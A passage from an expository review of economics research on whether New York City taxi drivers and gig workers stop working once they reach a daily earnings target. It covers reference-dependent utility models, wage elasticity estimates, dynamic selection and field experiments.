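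However, the corrected figures depend on very few days. Other drivers' earnings differ mainly from one date to the next, so the 712 shifts from 1988 provide little more than three days to compare. Farber also objected, in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, that the correction doesn't account for anything about a particular day that affects both pay and the wish to work. If the busiest of the three days also had the worst traffic, drivers might have gone home early because they were fed up with it.

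### A utility with a bend at the target

It helps to work out exactly what a driver with a target would do. In the bent utility described earlier, a dollar is worth 1 + α below the target T and 1 − α above it. Farber gives the cost of working h hours as

cost = θ h^(1+ν) / (1 + ν)

where θ sets how unpleasant work is and ν how fast the unpleasantness grows. The next bit of work then costs θh^ν per hour, and brings in W dollars per hour, where W is the wage. The driver carries on as long as those dollars are worth more than the work costs. There are three possibilities.

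If the wage is low, the driver gives up before reaching the target. Every dollar is still worth 1 + α, so the stopping point is where (1 + α)W = θh^ν, or

h = ((1 + α)W / θ)^(1/ν)

If the wage is high, the driver goes past the target, and the last dollars are worth only 1 − α each:

h = ((1 − α)W / θ)^(1/ν)

At wages in between, another hour is worth working just below the target and not worth working just above it. The driver stops at the target exactly, so

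h = T / W

In the first and last cases the elasticity is 1/ν, which is positive, and in the middle case it is −1. The boundaries of the middle case are the wages at which the other two formulas give an income of exactly T:

W* = (θ / (1 + α))^(1/(1+ν)) · T^(ν/(1+ν))

W** = (θ / (1 − α))^(1/(1+ν)) · T^(ν/(1+ν))

Suppose the target is $250, α is 0.2 and the cost of h hours is 3.136 h²/2. The boundaries are then about $25.56 and $31.30 an hour. (The odd-looking 3.136 makes a driver without a bend earn exactly $250 at a wage of $28.)

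| Wage | Hours with the bend | Day's income | Hours without the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | 9.18 | $220 | 7.65 |
| $26 | 9.62 | $250 | 8.29 |
| $30 | 8.33 | $250 | 9.57 |
| $34 | 8.67 | $295 | 10.84 |

At $30 an hour, for example, the driver reaches $250 after 8.33 hours. Working another hour would then lower the driver's utility by 26.1 units. The pay for that hour would add 36 units if the driver were still short of the target, but it adds only 24 now, so the driver goes home.

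Even this driver works longer when the wage is $26 than when it is $24, and longer at $34 than at $30. A positive elasticity therefore doesn't rule out a target if the wages in the data lie mostly outside the middle band. The width of the band depends on the bend, and without a bend the band disappears. Here the upper boundary is 22 per cent above the lower one.

The $250 target still needs an explanation. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people compare what they get with what they recently expected to get. On their theory, a driver who knows that Fridays pay $34 an hour has a higher target on Fridays. If the target is what the driver would earn without a bend, it rises to $369, and the driver works 10.84 hours to reach it. If a day that normally pays $28 an hour unexpectedly pays $34, the target is still $250 and the driver stops after 8.67 hours. So if targets follow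 expectations, drivers respond to expected changes in pay as the standard model predicts, and the target can be detected only from their response to unexpected changes.

### From daily hours to single decisions

In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, published in 2005, Farber abandoned daily elasticities because hourly earnings varied too much within a shift for a single number to serve as the day's wage. He instead estimated how the chance of stopping after each drop-off depends on the hours worked and money earned so far, along with the time, place, weather and driver. If two drivers have both worked eight hours and only one has reached an earnings target, that driver should be more likely to stop.

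Farber's data were 584 trip sheets from 21 drivers, covering June 2000 to May 2001. Hours predicted stopping well and income hardly did, but the sample was small. Thakral and Tô calculate from Farber's estimates that, after 8.5 hours, 10 per cent more income raised the chance of stopping by 1.2 per cent, with a margin of error from a 2.0 per cent fall to a 4.4 per cent rise. (These changes are relative to the existing chance, so a 10 per cent rise in a 13 per cent chance of stopping would make it about 14 per cent.) Estimates this imprecise can rule out a strong income target but not a weak one.

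Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, then modelled the income target directly, as an unobserved number that varies around an average for each driver. The chance of stopping rose sharply when a driver reached the estimated target. But the target varied greatly from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. Farber concluded that such targets were of little use for predicting when drivers stop work.

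### Targets for hours as well as income

Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, reanalysed the same trip sheets and came to the opposite conclusion. They made two changes. Following Kőszegi and Rabin, they set each driver's earnings target in advance, as the driver's average earnings on previous shifts on the same day of the week. Farber had assumed a driver's average target was the same all week, although the drivers in the sample earned more from Thursday to Sunday. Crawford and Meng also gave each driver a second target, for hours, so that in their model working longer than usual feels like a loss, as earning less than usual does.

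Suppose a driver usually earns $160 in 7.8 hours, and treats both figures as targets. On a bad day, at $16.70 an hour, the driver has earned $130 after 7.8 hours. On a good day, at $25.30 an hour, the driver passes $160 after about 6.3 hours. Crawford and Meng's estimates imply that the driver typically keeps working on both days until reaching both targets. The bad day lasts 9.58 hours, when income reaches $160, and the good day lasts 7.8 hours.

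| Wage | Hours predicted by Crawford and Meng's main estimates | What stops the driver |
|---|---|---|
| $16.70 | 9.58 | Income |
| $18.40 | 8.70 | Income |
| $20.30 | 7.88 | Income |
| $21.30 | 7.80 | Hours |
| $25.30 | 7.80 | Hours |

Hours fall as the wage rises and then stay level, which can produce a negative elasticity like the one Camerer found. In these estimates, a dollar below the usual income counts about 1.5 times as much as a dollar above it, and an hour beyond the usual shift length counts about 2.3 times as much as an hour within it.

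To test the idea with fewer assumptions, Crawford and Meng split the shifts by whether the driver earned more or less than usual in the first hour. After a good first hour, the driver will probably reach the income target first, so the hours target should determine when the shift ends. After a bad first hour, it should be the other way round. In the standard model, first-hour earnings should have almost no effect on whether income or hours matters.

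| First hour | Effect of another hour of work on the chance of stopping | Effect of another $100 on the chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Better than usual | 2.8 points | 3.5 points (not significant) |
| Worse than usual | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.7 points |

Only the effect of hours clearly changes with early luck. The two income estimates are nearly the same size and differ mainly in precision. The switch in statistical significance from hours to income, which Crawford and Meng emphasise, is therefore weaker evidence for an income target than it first appears.

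The other results depend a good deal on the choice of target. If targets vary by day of the week, passing the usual hours raises the chance of stopping by 15.5 percentage points, and passing the usual income raises it by 5.6. If each driver has the same targets all week, the increases are 3.0 and 2.0 points, and the predicted relation between wages and hours becomes positive. So two careful analyses of 584 trip sheets disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about what a driver expects to earn on a given day of the week.

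### Five years of trips

Even the electronic records did not settle whether drivers stop work once they have earned enough. For the study described earlier, Farber drew a random sample of 8,802 drivers from the 2009 to 2013 records, covering about five million shifts.

Farber first tested a suggestion, made by some economists after 1997, that taxis are hard to find in the rain because drivers earn money faster, reach their targets and go home. He matched the trips to hourly rainfall in Central Park. After adjusting for the hour, the day and the season, he found that cabs spent 4.8 per cent more time with a passenger when it rained but covered 2.4 per cent fewer miles with one, presumably because traffic was slower. These effects cancelled out, so hourly earnings didn't change. The number of cabs on the road still fell by about 7 per cent, which Farber explains by saying that driving in the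 rain is unpleasant and pays no better. His findings count against the suggestion that targets cause the shortage of taxis in the rain, but not against targets in general, because drivers with targets have no reason to go home earlier if rain doesn't raise their earnings.

Next, Farber asked how much of the variation in pay was unexpected. He averaged drivers' hourly earnings for each of the 43,824 hours in the five years. Lasting changes, mainly the fare increase of September 2012, accounted for 11 per cent of the variation. Another 77 per cent followed the calendar, such as the hour of the week, the season and holidays, so experienced drivers could have anticipated it. Only 12 per cent was unexpected. If targets follow expectations, drivers have already allowed for a busy Friday night when they set Friday's target, and they respond to it as the standard model predicts. In that case, targets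 could affect only how drivers react to the unexpected 12 per cent, so they can't explain the broad pattern of when drivers work.

However, Farber's figure of one eighth applies to averages over all the drivers on the road. Averaging removes individual luck, such as an unexpected trip to the airport, so individual drivers face larger surprises than the figure suggests.

Farber also repeated the 1997 analysis. Using each driver's own wage, and adjusting for the calendar and for differences between drivers, he got an elasticity of −0.10. When he instead used the average wage of a separate sample of drivers on the same day, he got +0.59. The figure was +0.37 for day shifts and +0.63 for night shifts, when drivers can more easily change their plans as the evening goes on. Camerer and his co-authors had made the same kind of correction and got figures near −1, but Farber had 1,826 days to compare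 instead of three or eight.

The worked example shows that a positive elasticity could still be consistent with a target if most days fell outside the middle band, which runs from about 9 per cent below the expected $28 to 12 per cent above it. In Farber's records, however, average earnings were within about 9 per cent of what the calendar predicted on roughly 95 per cent of days. A driver like the one in the example would have been working to the target on nearly all of those days. When Farber looked only at the half of the days with the smallest surprises, less than 2 per cent either way, the elasticity was lower, at 0.38, but still clearly positive. He took the difference as a weak hint that targets might matter a little on such days. Some drivers' own luck would have put them outside the band when average earnings were inside it, which weakens the test. Even so, these results are hard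 to reconcile with most drivers working to a fixed target.

Farber had enough shifts to estimate an elasticity for each driver as well. About 25 per cent of regular day drivers and 11 per cent of regular night drivers had negative estimates. The true shares are lower, because estimation error pushes some small positive elasticities below zero. Only about one driver in a thousand had an estimate below −0.5, and hardly any were close to −1. In an earlier sample of 66 drivers, Kirk Doran had found that about half became more likely to stop after a temporary rise in income. New drivers' elasticities rise as they work more shifts, but this bears more on whether targeting is a mistake than on whether drivers do it.

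Some signs of targeting remained in the final version of the study. Thakral and Tô calculate from its results that 10 per cent more income raised a day driver's chance of stopping after 8.5 hours by about 9 per cent, and a night driver's by less than 1 per cent. This is puzzling because night drivers have more freedom to stop when they like.

### A target that moves during the shift

Thakral and Tô suspected that the problem was treating a driver's earnings target as fixed for the day. They used the 2013 records, which cover 5.8 million shifts by over 37,000 drivers, and again examined the decision to stop or continue after each trip.

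They first had to separate the effect of income from that of hours. The two rise together during a shift, so a model that gets the effect of hours slightly wrong will also get the effect of income wrong. In simulations, they found that the earlier methods could show an income effect, in either direction, for drivers who quit after a fixed number of hours regardless of income. They therefore compared only trips that ended at nearly the same point in the shift, and let each driver have a different tendency to stop at that point. They estimate that a driver who has earned 10 per cent (about $26) more than usual after 8.5 hours is 3 per cent more likely to stop. The effect is about the same on day and night shifts, which resolves the puzzle in Farber's results.

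They then asked whether it matters when the extra $26 comes in. To a driver with a fixed daily target, it shouldn't.

| Hour in which the extra $26 came in | Change in the chance of stopping after 8.5 hours |
|---|---|
| First | +0.1% |
| Second | +0.4% |
| Third | −0.4% |
| Fourth | +1.0% |
| Fifth | +3.6% |
| Sixth | +4.9% |
| Seventh | +7.9% |
| Eighth | +10.2% |

Money earned in the first four hours has no clear effect on whether drivers stop, but money from the eighth hour has a considerable one. The chance of stopping at this point is 13.2 per cent, and the effect in the last row raises it to about 14.5 per cent.

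Thakral and Tô explain this with a reference point that gradually catches up with events. It starts the day at the driver's usual income for that day of the week. After each trip,

new reference point = θ × old reference point + (1 − θ) × income now expected for the day

(This θ is unrelated to the θ in Farber's cost of hours.) If θ is 1, the target never moves during the shift. If θ is 0, it adjusts at once, so the driver is never ahead of or behind it and behaves as if there were no target. They estimate that θ is 0.84 per trip, which means the target adjusts to about 40 per cent of a surprise within an hour and about 90 per cent within four.

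For example, a driver who expects to make $250 gets an unexpected $50 from an airport run. An hour later the reference point has risen to about $270, so the driver still feels $30 ahead and has less reason to go on. Four hours later it is about $295, and the driver feels only about $5 ahead. So a windfall in the second hour hardly affects when the driver goes home, but one in the eighth hour does. Thakral and Tô estimate that a dollar below the reference point is worth 2.6 times as much as a dollar above it. That would mean a bend of about 0.45 in Farber's formula.

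This helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Anyone who looks at the day's total income combines recent earnings, which affect when drivers stop, with earlier earnings, which don't, and so finds a weak effect. Similarly, an experimenter could give workers unexpected cash in the morning, see no change in when they stopped, and wrongly conclude that they had no income target.

Recent earnings might make a driver stop for other reasons. A profitable hour may also be tiring. To check this, Thakral and Tô used only the variation in earnings that came from how fast nearby traffic was moving, and still found a strong effect of recent earnings, though the estimate was less precise. Good hours also tend to come before other good hours, which should keep drivers on the road rather than make them stop in expectation of a slowdown. The effect did not come from beginners or from drivers short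 of cash. New drivers responded no more strongly than experienced ones, and drivers who owned their cabs, and so had some wealth or credit, responded more strongly than the rest.

The 3 per cent figure is uncertain. Thakral and Tô applied Farber's methods to the 2013 records, with the same adjustments for place, time and weather, and got estimates from about 1 to 4 per cent.

### Cancelled bookings and hidden reference points

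Surprises can be studied more directly when they affect one driver at a time. Duong, Chu and Yao (2023), in *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows*, studied drivers in Singapore whose passengers cancelled a booking or failed to turn up. These events happen to drivers largely by chance and leave them with less money than expected. Drivers worked longer afterwards and earned more per hour, whereas the standard model predicts that they would carry on much as before. They took shorter breaks, drove faster and went to busier places. Drivers with flexible schedules tended to extend their shifts, while those who could more easily raise their hourly earnings did that instead.

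The details match a bent utility quite well. The effect on stopping was strongest when the driver's income was near the average for a shift and disappeared when it was much lower or higher, as expected if the value of a dollar changes near that point. It was also strongest in the first hour and faded quickly, much as in New York. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* reports that the results held after adjusting for the time lost, which makes it less likely that drivers were just making up for the wasted wait. I find this the most convincing evidence for targets, because market conditions and drivers' own choices can't easily explain the surprises themselves.

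All these researchers had to decide in advance what the reference point was. Petterson (2024), in *Estimation of a Latent Reference Point*, tried to avoid that by treating it as a variable known to the driver but hidden from the analyst, in a model of the kind Rust used for bus engines. Part of the reference point follows a forecast of the day's income, based on past shifts with similar hours and takings. The rest can move up or down after each trip, with probabilities that the analyst estimates from when the driver stops work. Petterson fitted this model separately to each New York driver with more than 6,000 trips in 2013.

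Petterson simulated 100,000 shifts using the estimates for one randomly chosen driver, with and without a surprise in earnings, to see how the reference point behaves. An extra $25 after eight hours immediately raised the reference point by about $31, and it then settled about $20 above its original path. A $25 shortfall barely moved it. It took a shortfall of about $52 to lower the reference point by as much as the $25 gain had raised it. A surprise on the second trip of the day had very little effect in either direction. The forecast explained much, but not all, of the movement.

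Petterson agrees with Thakral and Tô that surprises wear off within hours, but the two accounts differ on what happens just after a windfall. Petterson's simulated driver is about $6 further below the reference point just after the $25 windfall than before it, whereas Thakral and Tô's drivers are ahead of theirs and more inclined to stop. That comparison involves only one simulated driver, so I wouldn't put much weight on it. The drivers fell into two groups, those with a marked estimated bend and those with almost none, which suggests that asking whether taxi drivers as a group have targets may be the wrong question.

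### Evidence from other workers

Recent studies of other people who choose their own hours have similarly mixed results. Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Unanticipated Shocks and Gig Labor Supply*, studied how gig riders react to setbacks such as complaints, low ratings and cancellations. Only events in the previous 20 minutes affected whether a rider stopped work, and effects on how hard riders worked had mostly gone after about an hour. This adjustment was even faster than the one in New York. Riders who had a setback late in the shift also worked harder to recover from it, which Zhang and Fu interpret as a sign that these riders were nearing a daily target.

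Another approach is to ask people whether they have a target. In *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026), some workers said they set themselves weekly goals for earnings, hours or number of tasks. Their hours responded to unexpected changes in pay in much the same way as other workers' hours. The one exception was that people with an earnings goal responded less to one measure of the hourly wage, but with a dozen such comparisons, one exception could easily be chance. People with an earnings goal also worked more hours at any given wage. These results suggest that people can have a goal without it determining when they stop. They are only weak evidence about daily targets, because someone with a weekly goal can make up for a bad day later in the week.

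### What both camps accept

Neither side in the dispute now thinks that most drivers stop work once they have earned a fixed daily sum. In Crawford and Meng's model, drivers' targets change with the day of the week, and in Thakral and Tô's they change from trip to trip. Both sides also expect drivers to work more when they know in advance that pay will be good, as Farber found and as Kőszegi and Rabin's theory predicts.

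In the studies, time at work also affects the decision to stop more than money does. In Thakral and Tô's results, the chance of stopping after a trip rises from 2 per cent after about five hours to 28 per cent after ten and a half. At 8.5 hours, another ten minutes of work raises that chance by over 7 per cent, more than twice the effect of an extra $26 in earnings. Drivers also differ, and some show no sign of a target.

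Researchers still disagree about why drivers are modestly more likely to stop after a good recent spell. Crawford and Meng, like Thakral and Tô, see this as evidence that drivers value an extra dollar less once they have done better than expected. Buchholz, Shum and Xu argue that a driver who plans ahead could make the same choices without any target.

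## Can the same stopping decisions be explained without an earnings target?

Buchholz and colleagues argue that drivers who value every dollar equally and look ahead would produce both of the main findings behind the target theory, the negative wage elasticities reported in 1997 and the tendency to stop after a good recent hour. Suppose a driver takes a passenger from Manhattan to Queens late in a shift, collects a good fare and goes home. In their explanation, the driver stops because Queens is a poor place to find the next passenger, which leaves little to gain by staying out. The target theory would attribute the same decision to the fare putting the driver ahead of the income expected for the day.

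Their argument depends on two facts about how earnings change within a shift, which they take from the electronic records for 2012.

### Longer shifts contain more breaks

Buchholz and colleagues divided each shift into spells that run from one drop-off to the next, so each spell includes both the wait and the ride. They found that a driver who has been working for longer earns less per hour than other drivers in the same borough at the same time of the week. Over a typical shift of eight or nine hours, a driver's average hourly pay since the start of the shift falls by about $2 relative to the others. The fall comes from longer gaps between passengers, as fares per trip rise slightly.

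The records don't separate resting from searching, so Buchholz and colleagues look at the straight-line distance from each drop-off to the next pickup. If drivers were getting worse at searching, they would have to go further to find a passenger. But the distance hardly changes until the ninth hour, and by the eleventh it has grown by only about a tenth of a mile. The researchers conclude that drivers mostly take more or longer breaks. This evidence is indirect, because a driver who sits in a taxi queue or circles the block also ends up close to the last drop-off.

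Breaks can make drivers appear to work less when pay is good. For example, a driver might earn $33 for every hour of actual work, resting for 10 minutes in a six-hour shift and 90 minutes in a ten-hour shift. Counting breaks, the short shift averages about $32 an hour and the long one about $28. An economist who compared shift length with average pay would find that this driver works longer when pay is lower, although the pay for actual work never changed.

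Camerer and his co-authors used other drivers' hourly earnings in place of each driver's own, but Buchholz and colleagues argue that this doesn't remove the problem. Their claim isn't obvious, because if some drivers happen to work long shifts and others short ones, the differences should mostly cancel out in the average. The problem remains, however, if something other than pay, such as a holiday, leads many drivers to work longer on the same day. They would all rest more, so average hourly pay would fall on the same days that hours rose.

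To see how much breaks matter, Buchholz and colleagues repeated the 1997 analysis and Farber's on the 2012 records, removing breaks more thoroughly each time.

| How they counted hours | Elasticity, 1997 method | Elasticity, Farber's method |
|---|---|---|
| Whole shift | −0.680 | 0.516 |
| Without waiting time beyond 30 minutes | −0.365 | 0.970 |
| Without waiting time beyond 10 minutes | 0.047 | 1.507 |
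| With typical waits in place of actual ones | 0.416 | 1.872 |

In the 1997 column, removing breaks is enough to turn the elasticity from negative to positive. But breaks can't fully explain the negative figures. The first row includes all breaks in both columns, and Farber's method still gives a positive elasticity there, mainly because it adjusts for more differences between drivers and between weeks.

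The corrections may also go too far. A driver who works exactly nine hours every day might carry 24 passengers on a busy day and 20 on a slow day, with each ride taking 12 minutes. If an analyst replaces the actual waits with a typical wait of 12.5 minutes, the busy day seems to last 9.8 hours and the slow day 8.2. The correction alone makes the driver appear to work longer when business is good. Cutting off long waits has a similar effect, since many long waits on a slow day are unsuccessful searches. The figure of 1.872 is about twice the highest elasticity that Buchholz and colleagues get from their own model, which suggests that the corrections inflated it in a similar way.

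Economists on the other side of the dispute also distrust daily elasticities. In *Online Appendix to Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Thakral and Tô (2021) describe the same problem in reverse. If pay rises through the evening, longer shifts have higher average pay, and a driver whose hours don't depend on pay will seem to have a positive elasticity. Average pay rises between about ten and half past one on weekend nights but falls on weekday nights. For the same drivers, the estimated elasticities for the two kinds of night differed by a full point.

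### Good fares to poor places

The second fact is that most rides start in Manhattan, so a trip that ends in another borough is usually long. The driver has a paying passenger for most of that time and earns well, but then often has to drive back empty.

| Where the trip ends | Hourly earnings on that trip, compared with a trip ending in Manhattan | Hourly earnings on the next trip, compared with starting from Manhattan |
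|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn | +$4.61 | −$6.65 |
| Queens | +$10.92 | −$10.40 |
| The Bronx | +$14.14 | −$16.48 |
| Newark airport | +$53.28 | −$25.26 |

The next spell of work earns about $41 an hour after a drop-off in Manhattan and about $31 after one in Queens. A driver who values an hour off at $35 should therefore keep working in Manhattan and go home from Queens, whatever the day's takings. But if a large fare took the driver to Queens, an analyst could easily conclude that the fare was the reason for stopping.

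Thakral and Tô had partly dealt with this possibility. When they adjusted for the neighbourhood of the last drop-off, the effect of an extra $26 in the eighth hour fell from a 16.5 per cent rise in the chance of stopping to the 10.2 per cent reported earlier, so location explains more than a third of the original effect. Drivers may also stop in outer areas because they live there or the garage is nearby. When Thakral and Tô allowed for each driver's tendency to stop in particular places, the overall effect of income became stronger.

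Thakral and Tô find that good hours tend to come before other good hours. This can be true alongside Buchholz and colleagues' seemingly contrary finding, because it is about average earnings across all drivers. A busy night raises everyone's pay for several hours, whereas a trip to Queens raises one driver's pay for half an hour and then lowers it. Thakral and Tô's result therefore doesn't rule out the location explanation.

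Buchholz and colleagues repeated Thakral and Tô's analysis with two changes. They looked at drivers just after the eighth hour instead of around eight and a half hours, because the original measure of total income included money earned after the eighth hour. They also split income by whether the trip ended in an area where the next spell usually pays well or badly. Each figure in the table is the percentage change in the chance of stopping when a driver earns an extra 1 per cent of the day's income in the hour shown.

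| When the driver earned the money | All trips, wider window | All trips, just after hour eight | Trips to better areas | Trips to worse areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth hour | 0.55 | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.39 (not significant) |
| Seventh hour | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Eighth hour | 1.06 | 0.11 (not significant) | −1.62 | 4.48 |

The bottom row supports the location explanation. Drivers who earned more in the eighth hour were much more likely to stop if the money came from trips to poor areas, and less likely if it came from trips to good ones. A driver with an earnings target should react to the money the same way wherever the trip ended.

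The location explanation fits the seventh hour less well. That hour's effect is the largest in the second column, and it comes from trips to better areas, where the explanation predicts no such effect. The regressions also already adjust for the neighbourhood of the latest drop-off, so the contrast in the bottom row must come from something the adjustment misses. For example, Queens may be a much worse place to look for passengers at two in the morning than at noon.

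### A driver who looks ahead

To show that planning alone could produce these patterns, Buchholz and colleagues built a model of a driver without a target. The utility of a shift is

U = r − C(h)

where r is the total fares, h is the hours worked and C(h) is the cost of those hours to the driver, in dollars. C is a quadratic function, so the cost of one more hour can rise steadily through the shift. After each drop-off, the driver compares

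going home: r − C(h)

taking another trip: r + E[fare] − E[C(h + time)] + the value of being able to choose again

The time includes the search and the ride. Each option also has a random private term, as in Rust's model of engine replacement. The takings so far, r, appear in both lines and cancel out. A driver who has made $300 and one who has made $200 therefore make the same decision if they have worked the same hours and face the same prospects. Past income can matter only if it helps predict future income.

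Buchholz and colleagues estimated those prospects directly from the records. They divided takings into 20 bands of about $36, time worked into 20 bands of about 47 minutes, and location into Manhattan, Brooklyn and Queens, which gives 1,200 possible situations. For each one, they counted how often the next trip led to each of the others, separately for day and night shifts, weekdays and weekends, and five kinds of day ranked by average earnings. These counts include the growing breaks and the poor hours after a trip to Queens. They also reflect competition from other drivers, so the researchers didn't need to model how drivers and passengers find each other.

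They assumed that everyone stops by the fifteenth hour and worked backwards to find the value of continuing in each situation. Then they searched for the costs that made the observed decisions most likely, separately for eight groups of shifts (day or night, weekday or weekend, and driver-owned or fleet cab).

For owner-drivers on weekday day shifts, the estimated cost of working the last hour is $40.73, while average earnings in that hour are $36.94. Across the eight groups, the cost ranges from about $41 to $59 and the earnings from about $37 to $41. On average, drivers therefore stop when the cost of an hour's work is about equal to their earnings or higher. The cost can be well above the earnings because new private reasons to stop or carry on arise after every trip, and some of them keep the driver working.

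These cost estimates are very imprecise. Their standard errors are about $15 to $20, so the estimate of $40.73 is compatible with anything from about $4 to $78. The rise in cost during a shift may not be due to tiredness, because it is steepest for fleet drivers on day shifts, who have to return the cab at around five o'clock.

A more serious concern is that Buchholz and colleagues partly imposed the rise in the hourly cost of time that they estimated. About two thirds of the variation in hours is between different shifts by the same driver, so much of the stopping looks random. In their first estimates for a few groups, noise accounted for nearly all of it and every hour had the same cost. These estimates fitted the timing of drivers' decisions poorly, so the researchers added a penalty for large amounts of noise and chose the smallest one that removed the constant hourly costs in every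 group. This is a reasonable way to get a better fit, but it means that the inferred cost of time again depends on the assumed noise.

The rising burden of work also determines how strongly drivers respond to pay. Buchholz and colleagues simulated a pay rise for one driver at a time, using a version of the model in which some drivers within each group find work more burdensome than others. With a 5 per cent rise, the average shift lengthened from 7.47 to 7.71 hours, an elasticity of 0.64. With a 25 per cent rise, it reached 9.21 hours, an elasticity of 0.93. The standard errors are nearly 0.3, so these elasticities don't differ clearly from Farber's estimate of 0.59. They apply only when a single driver's pay rises, because a rise for everyone also changes how long drivers wait for passengers.

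### Reproducing the evidence for targets

Buchholz and colleagues then simulated about 69,000 shifts with their estimated model and analysed them by the 1997 method. The elasticity was −0.602, although no simulated driver has a target and all of them would work longer if their own pay rose. So even if one rejects the rest of the argument, a negative elasticity from this method isn't good evidence that drivers have targets.

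It is less clear that the model describes real drivers. The same method applied to the real records for the same two months gives only −0.190, so the effect is three times as strong in the simulated drivers. Buchholz and colleagues take this to mean that their model fully captures the supposedly irrational behaviour, but it could also mean that the simulation exaggerates the bias. The difference may partly arise because the simulated days vary only by five earnings levels and by weekday or weekend, while the real records contain about sixty dates.

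The simulated drivers also react to recent income, though not quite as Thakral and Tô found. Extra income in the seventh hour raises their chance of stopping, with estimates from 0.70 to 1.33 on the scale of the last table. Income in the eighth hour has no clear effect. By Thakral and Tô's account, the model misses the most important part of the pattern, but if Buchholz and colleagues are right about the timing problem, there is little overall eighth-hour effect to reproduce. The simulation can't settle this because its estimates are too imprecise to rule out an eighth-hour effect as large as the one Thakral and Tô report.

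The model also leaves out some of the trips that best illustrate the location explanation. Buchholz and colleagues dropped every shift that included a trip to Newark, the Bronx or Staten Island, because they had too few of these trips to estimate what usually follows them.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that drivers lack targets, since two different models can predict the same behaviour. A fair comparison would use a model that allows for planning ahead and a bend in drivers' utility, then check whether the bend is still needed to explain when they stop. Thakral and Tô tested for a bend, but in their model drivers look only one trip ahead. Buchholz and colleagues let drivers plan the whole shift but assumed no bend. The hidden-reference-point model described earlier has both features, and its estimates show a marked bend for only some New York drivers.

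Buchholz and colleagues also accept that an earnings target might be a useful rule of thumb that leads to much the same decisions as careful planning. A driver who goes home after a lucrative late trip to Queens might be following such a rule without estimating the next hour's earnings.

### Do drivers choose how much to rest?

This model assumes that breaks come as a shift gets longer, and that drivers don't choose them. But a driver who has earned a lot might take a long lunch instead of going home early. That would be a kind of income targeting, and the model would attribute it to the job rather than to the driver's aims.

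Buchholz and colleagues found that when a driver earned about $32 more than usual in the first four hours, earnings in the next four were only about $1 higher, so a lucky start apparently doesn't change how hard drivers work.

The data also include over a million cases in which two drivers who had worked the same number of minutes dropped off passengers within 200 metres and one minute of each other. The two drivers had the same prospects but had earned different amounts. An extra $100 shortened a driver's shift by about 14 seconds, with a margin of error of just under a minute. If many drivers were working towards a fixed daily sum, the one who had earned more should have gone home noticeably sooner.

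This is a neat test of a fixed target, but it compares different people. Drivers who earn more per hour may also like to work longer, which would hide any tendency to stop once they have enough. For example, Thakral and Tô found no relation between income and stopping when they adjusted only for time worked. When they allowed for differences between drivers, 10 per cent more income raised the chance of stopping by 4.4 per cent. The test also doesn't separate recent earnings from earlier ones, so it is weaker evidence against a target that moves during the shift.

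Evidence from another job shows directly that people choose their breaks. *Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?* (Bessone and Pugliese, 2021) analyses an experiment with 452 data-entry workers in Chennai, India, who could rest when they liked and, on most days, leave when they liked. About every half hour of typing, a computer randomly set pay per character at either a high rate or a quarter of that rate. At the high rate, workers spent about a minute less on breaks per session, compared with an average of just under two minutes. If taxi drivers also rest more when business is slow, removing their breaks from the data removes part of the response to pay that economists want to measure.

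### Who is still working?

Bessone and Pugliese's main point is that there is another way workers can seem to have earnings targets when they don't. Suppose half of a group of workers are tired today and half are fresh, and the analyst can't tell which. If pay is high in one session, everyone stays. If it is low, the tired workers leave and only the fresh ones remain. In the next session, each remaining tired worker has a 50 per cent chance of leaving, and each fresh worker a 10 per cent chance. So 30 per cent of the remaining workers leave after high pay, but only 10 per cent after low pay. High earnings seem to make people stop, but the rates differ only because the tired workers were still there after high pay. Bessone and Pugliese call this dynamic selection.

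It can also make recent earnings seem more important than earlier ones. Work becomes harder as the day goes on, so someone who stays for a badly paid session in the seventh hour is probably fresher than someone who stayed for one in the second. Bessone and Pugliese prove that when there are only two rates of pay, the false effect is never stronger for earlier sessions than for recent ones. With three or more rates, it can be stronger for either.

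At first, the Chennai workers' stopping decisions looked much like those of New York's taxi drivers. High pay in the previous four sessions raised their chance of stopping by about 4 percentage points, from 14 per cent, and pay in the most recent session had the largest effect. Bessone and Pugliese then looked only at workers whose last session had paid the low rate. Anyone who stays for low pay late in the day has already shown that they are fairly fresh, so their earlier earnings should give no further information about how tired they are. Among these workers, earlier pay had no significant overall effect on stopping, output or breaks. Earlier pay also had no overall effect on output or breaks on days when workers received a bonus for staying until exactly five o'clock, which meant very few dropped out early.

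The method can't measure the effect of pay in the previous session, although the most recent earnings matter most in Thakral and Tô's account. The workers also couldn't see their exact total for the day, but they could estimate it from the rates on the screen.

Nobody has shown how much of the New York pattern comes from dynamic selection. Thakral and Tô let each driver have a different tendency to stop at each point in the shift, but this doesn't capture the difference between a driver's good and bad days. They also tested their method on simulated drivers with no income effect, and it correctly found none. But those drivers neither looked ahead nor had tired days, so the test doesn't rule out either explanation in this section.

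### Experiments with pay

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who earns more. Joshua Angrist, Sydnee Caldwell and Jonathan Hall offered Uber drivers the chance to pay for a lease instead of the company's commission, and Buchholz and colleagues report resulting elasticities between 1.2 and 1.8. The elasticities for total working time would probably be lower, because many Uber drivers have another job and can move hours from one to the other.

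In *Reservation Wages and Workers' Valuation of Job Flexibility*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2020) used an experiment that varied the pay Uber drivers could expect at particular times. They measured whether a driver worked at all in a given hour and found an average elasticity of 0.46. Estimates made without the experiment were much too low, even after adjusting for the driver, the day and the hour. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because events and bad weather bring more passengers but also make driving harder. Farber raised the same objection to the 1997 study.

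Drivers in the experiment also worked more in the hours before and after the better-paid period. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed cost of starting a shift, which drivers who are already out don't incur again by continuing. The result counts against a fixed daily earnings target, which would make drivers more likely to stop soon after a well-paid hour. It doesn't rule out a target based on expectations, which would have risen because the drivers knew about the higher pay in advance. Chen and colleagues also found no sign that tiredness mattered much, though Uber drivers usually work far fewer hours a day than taxi drivers.

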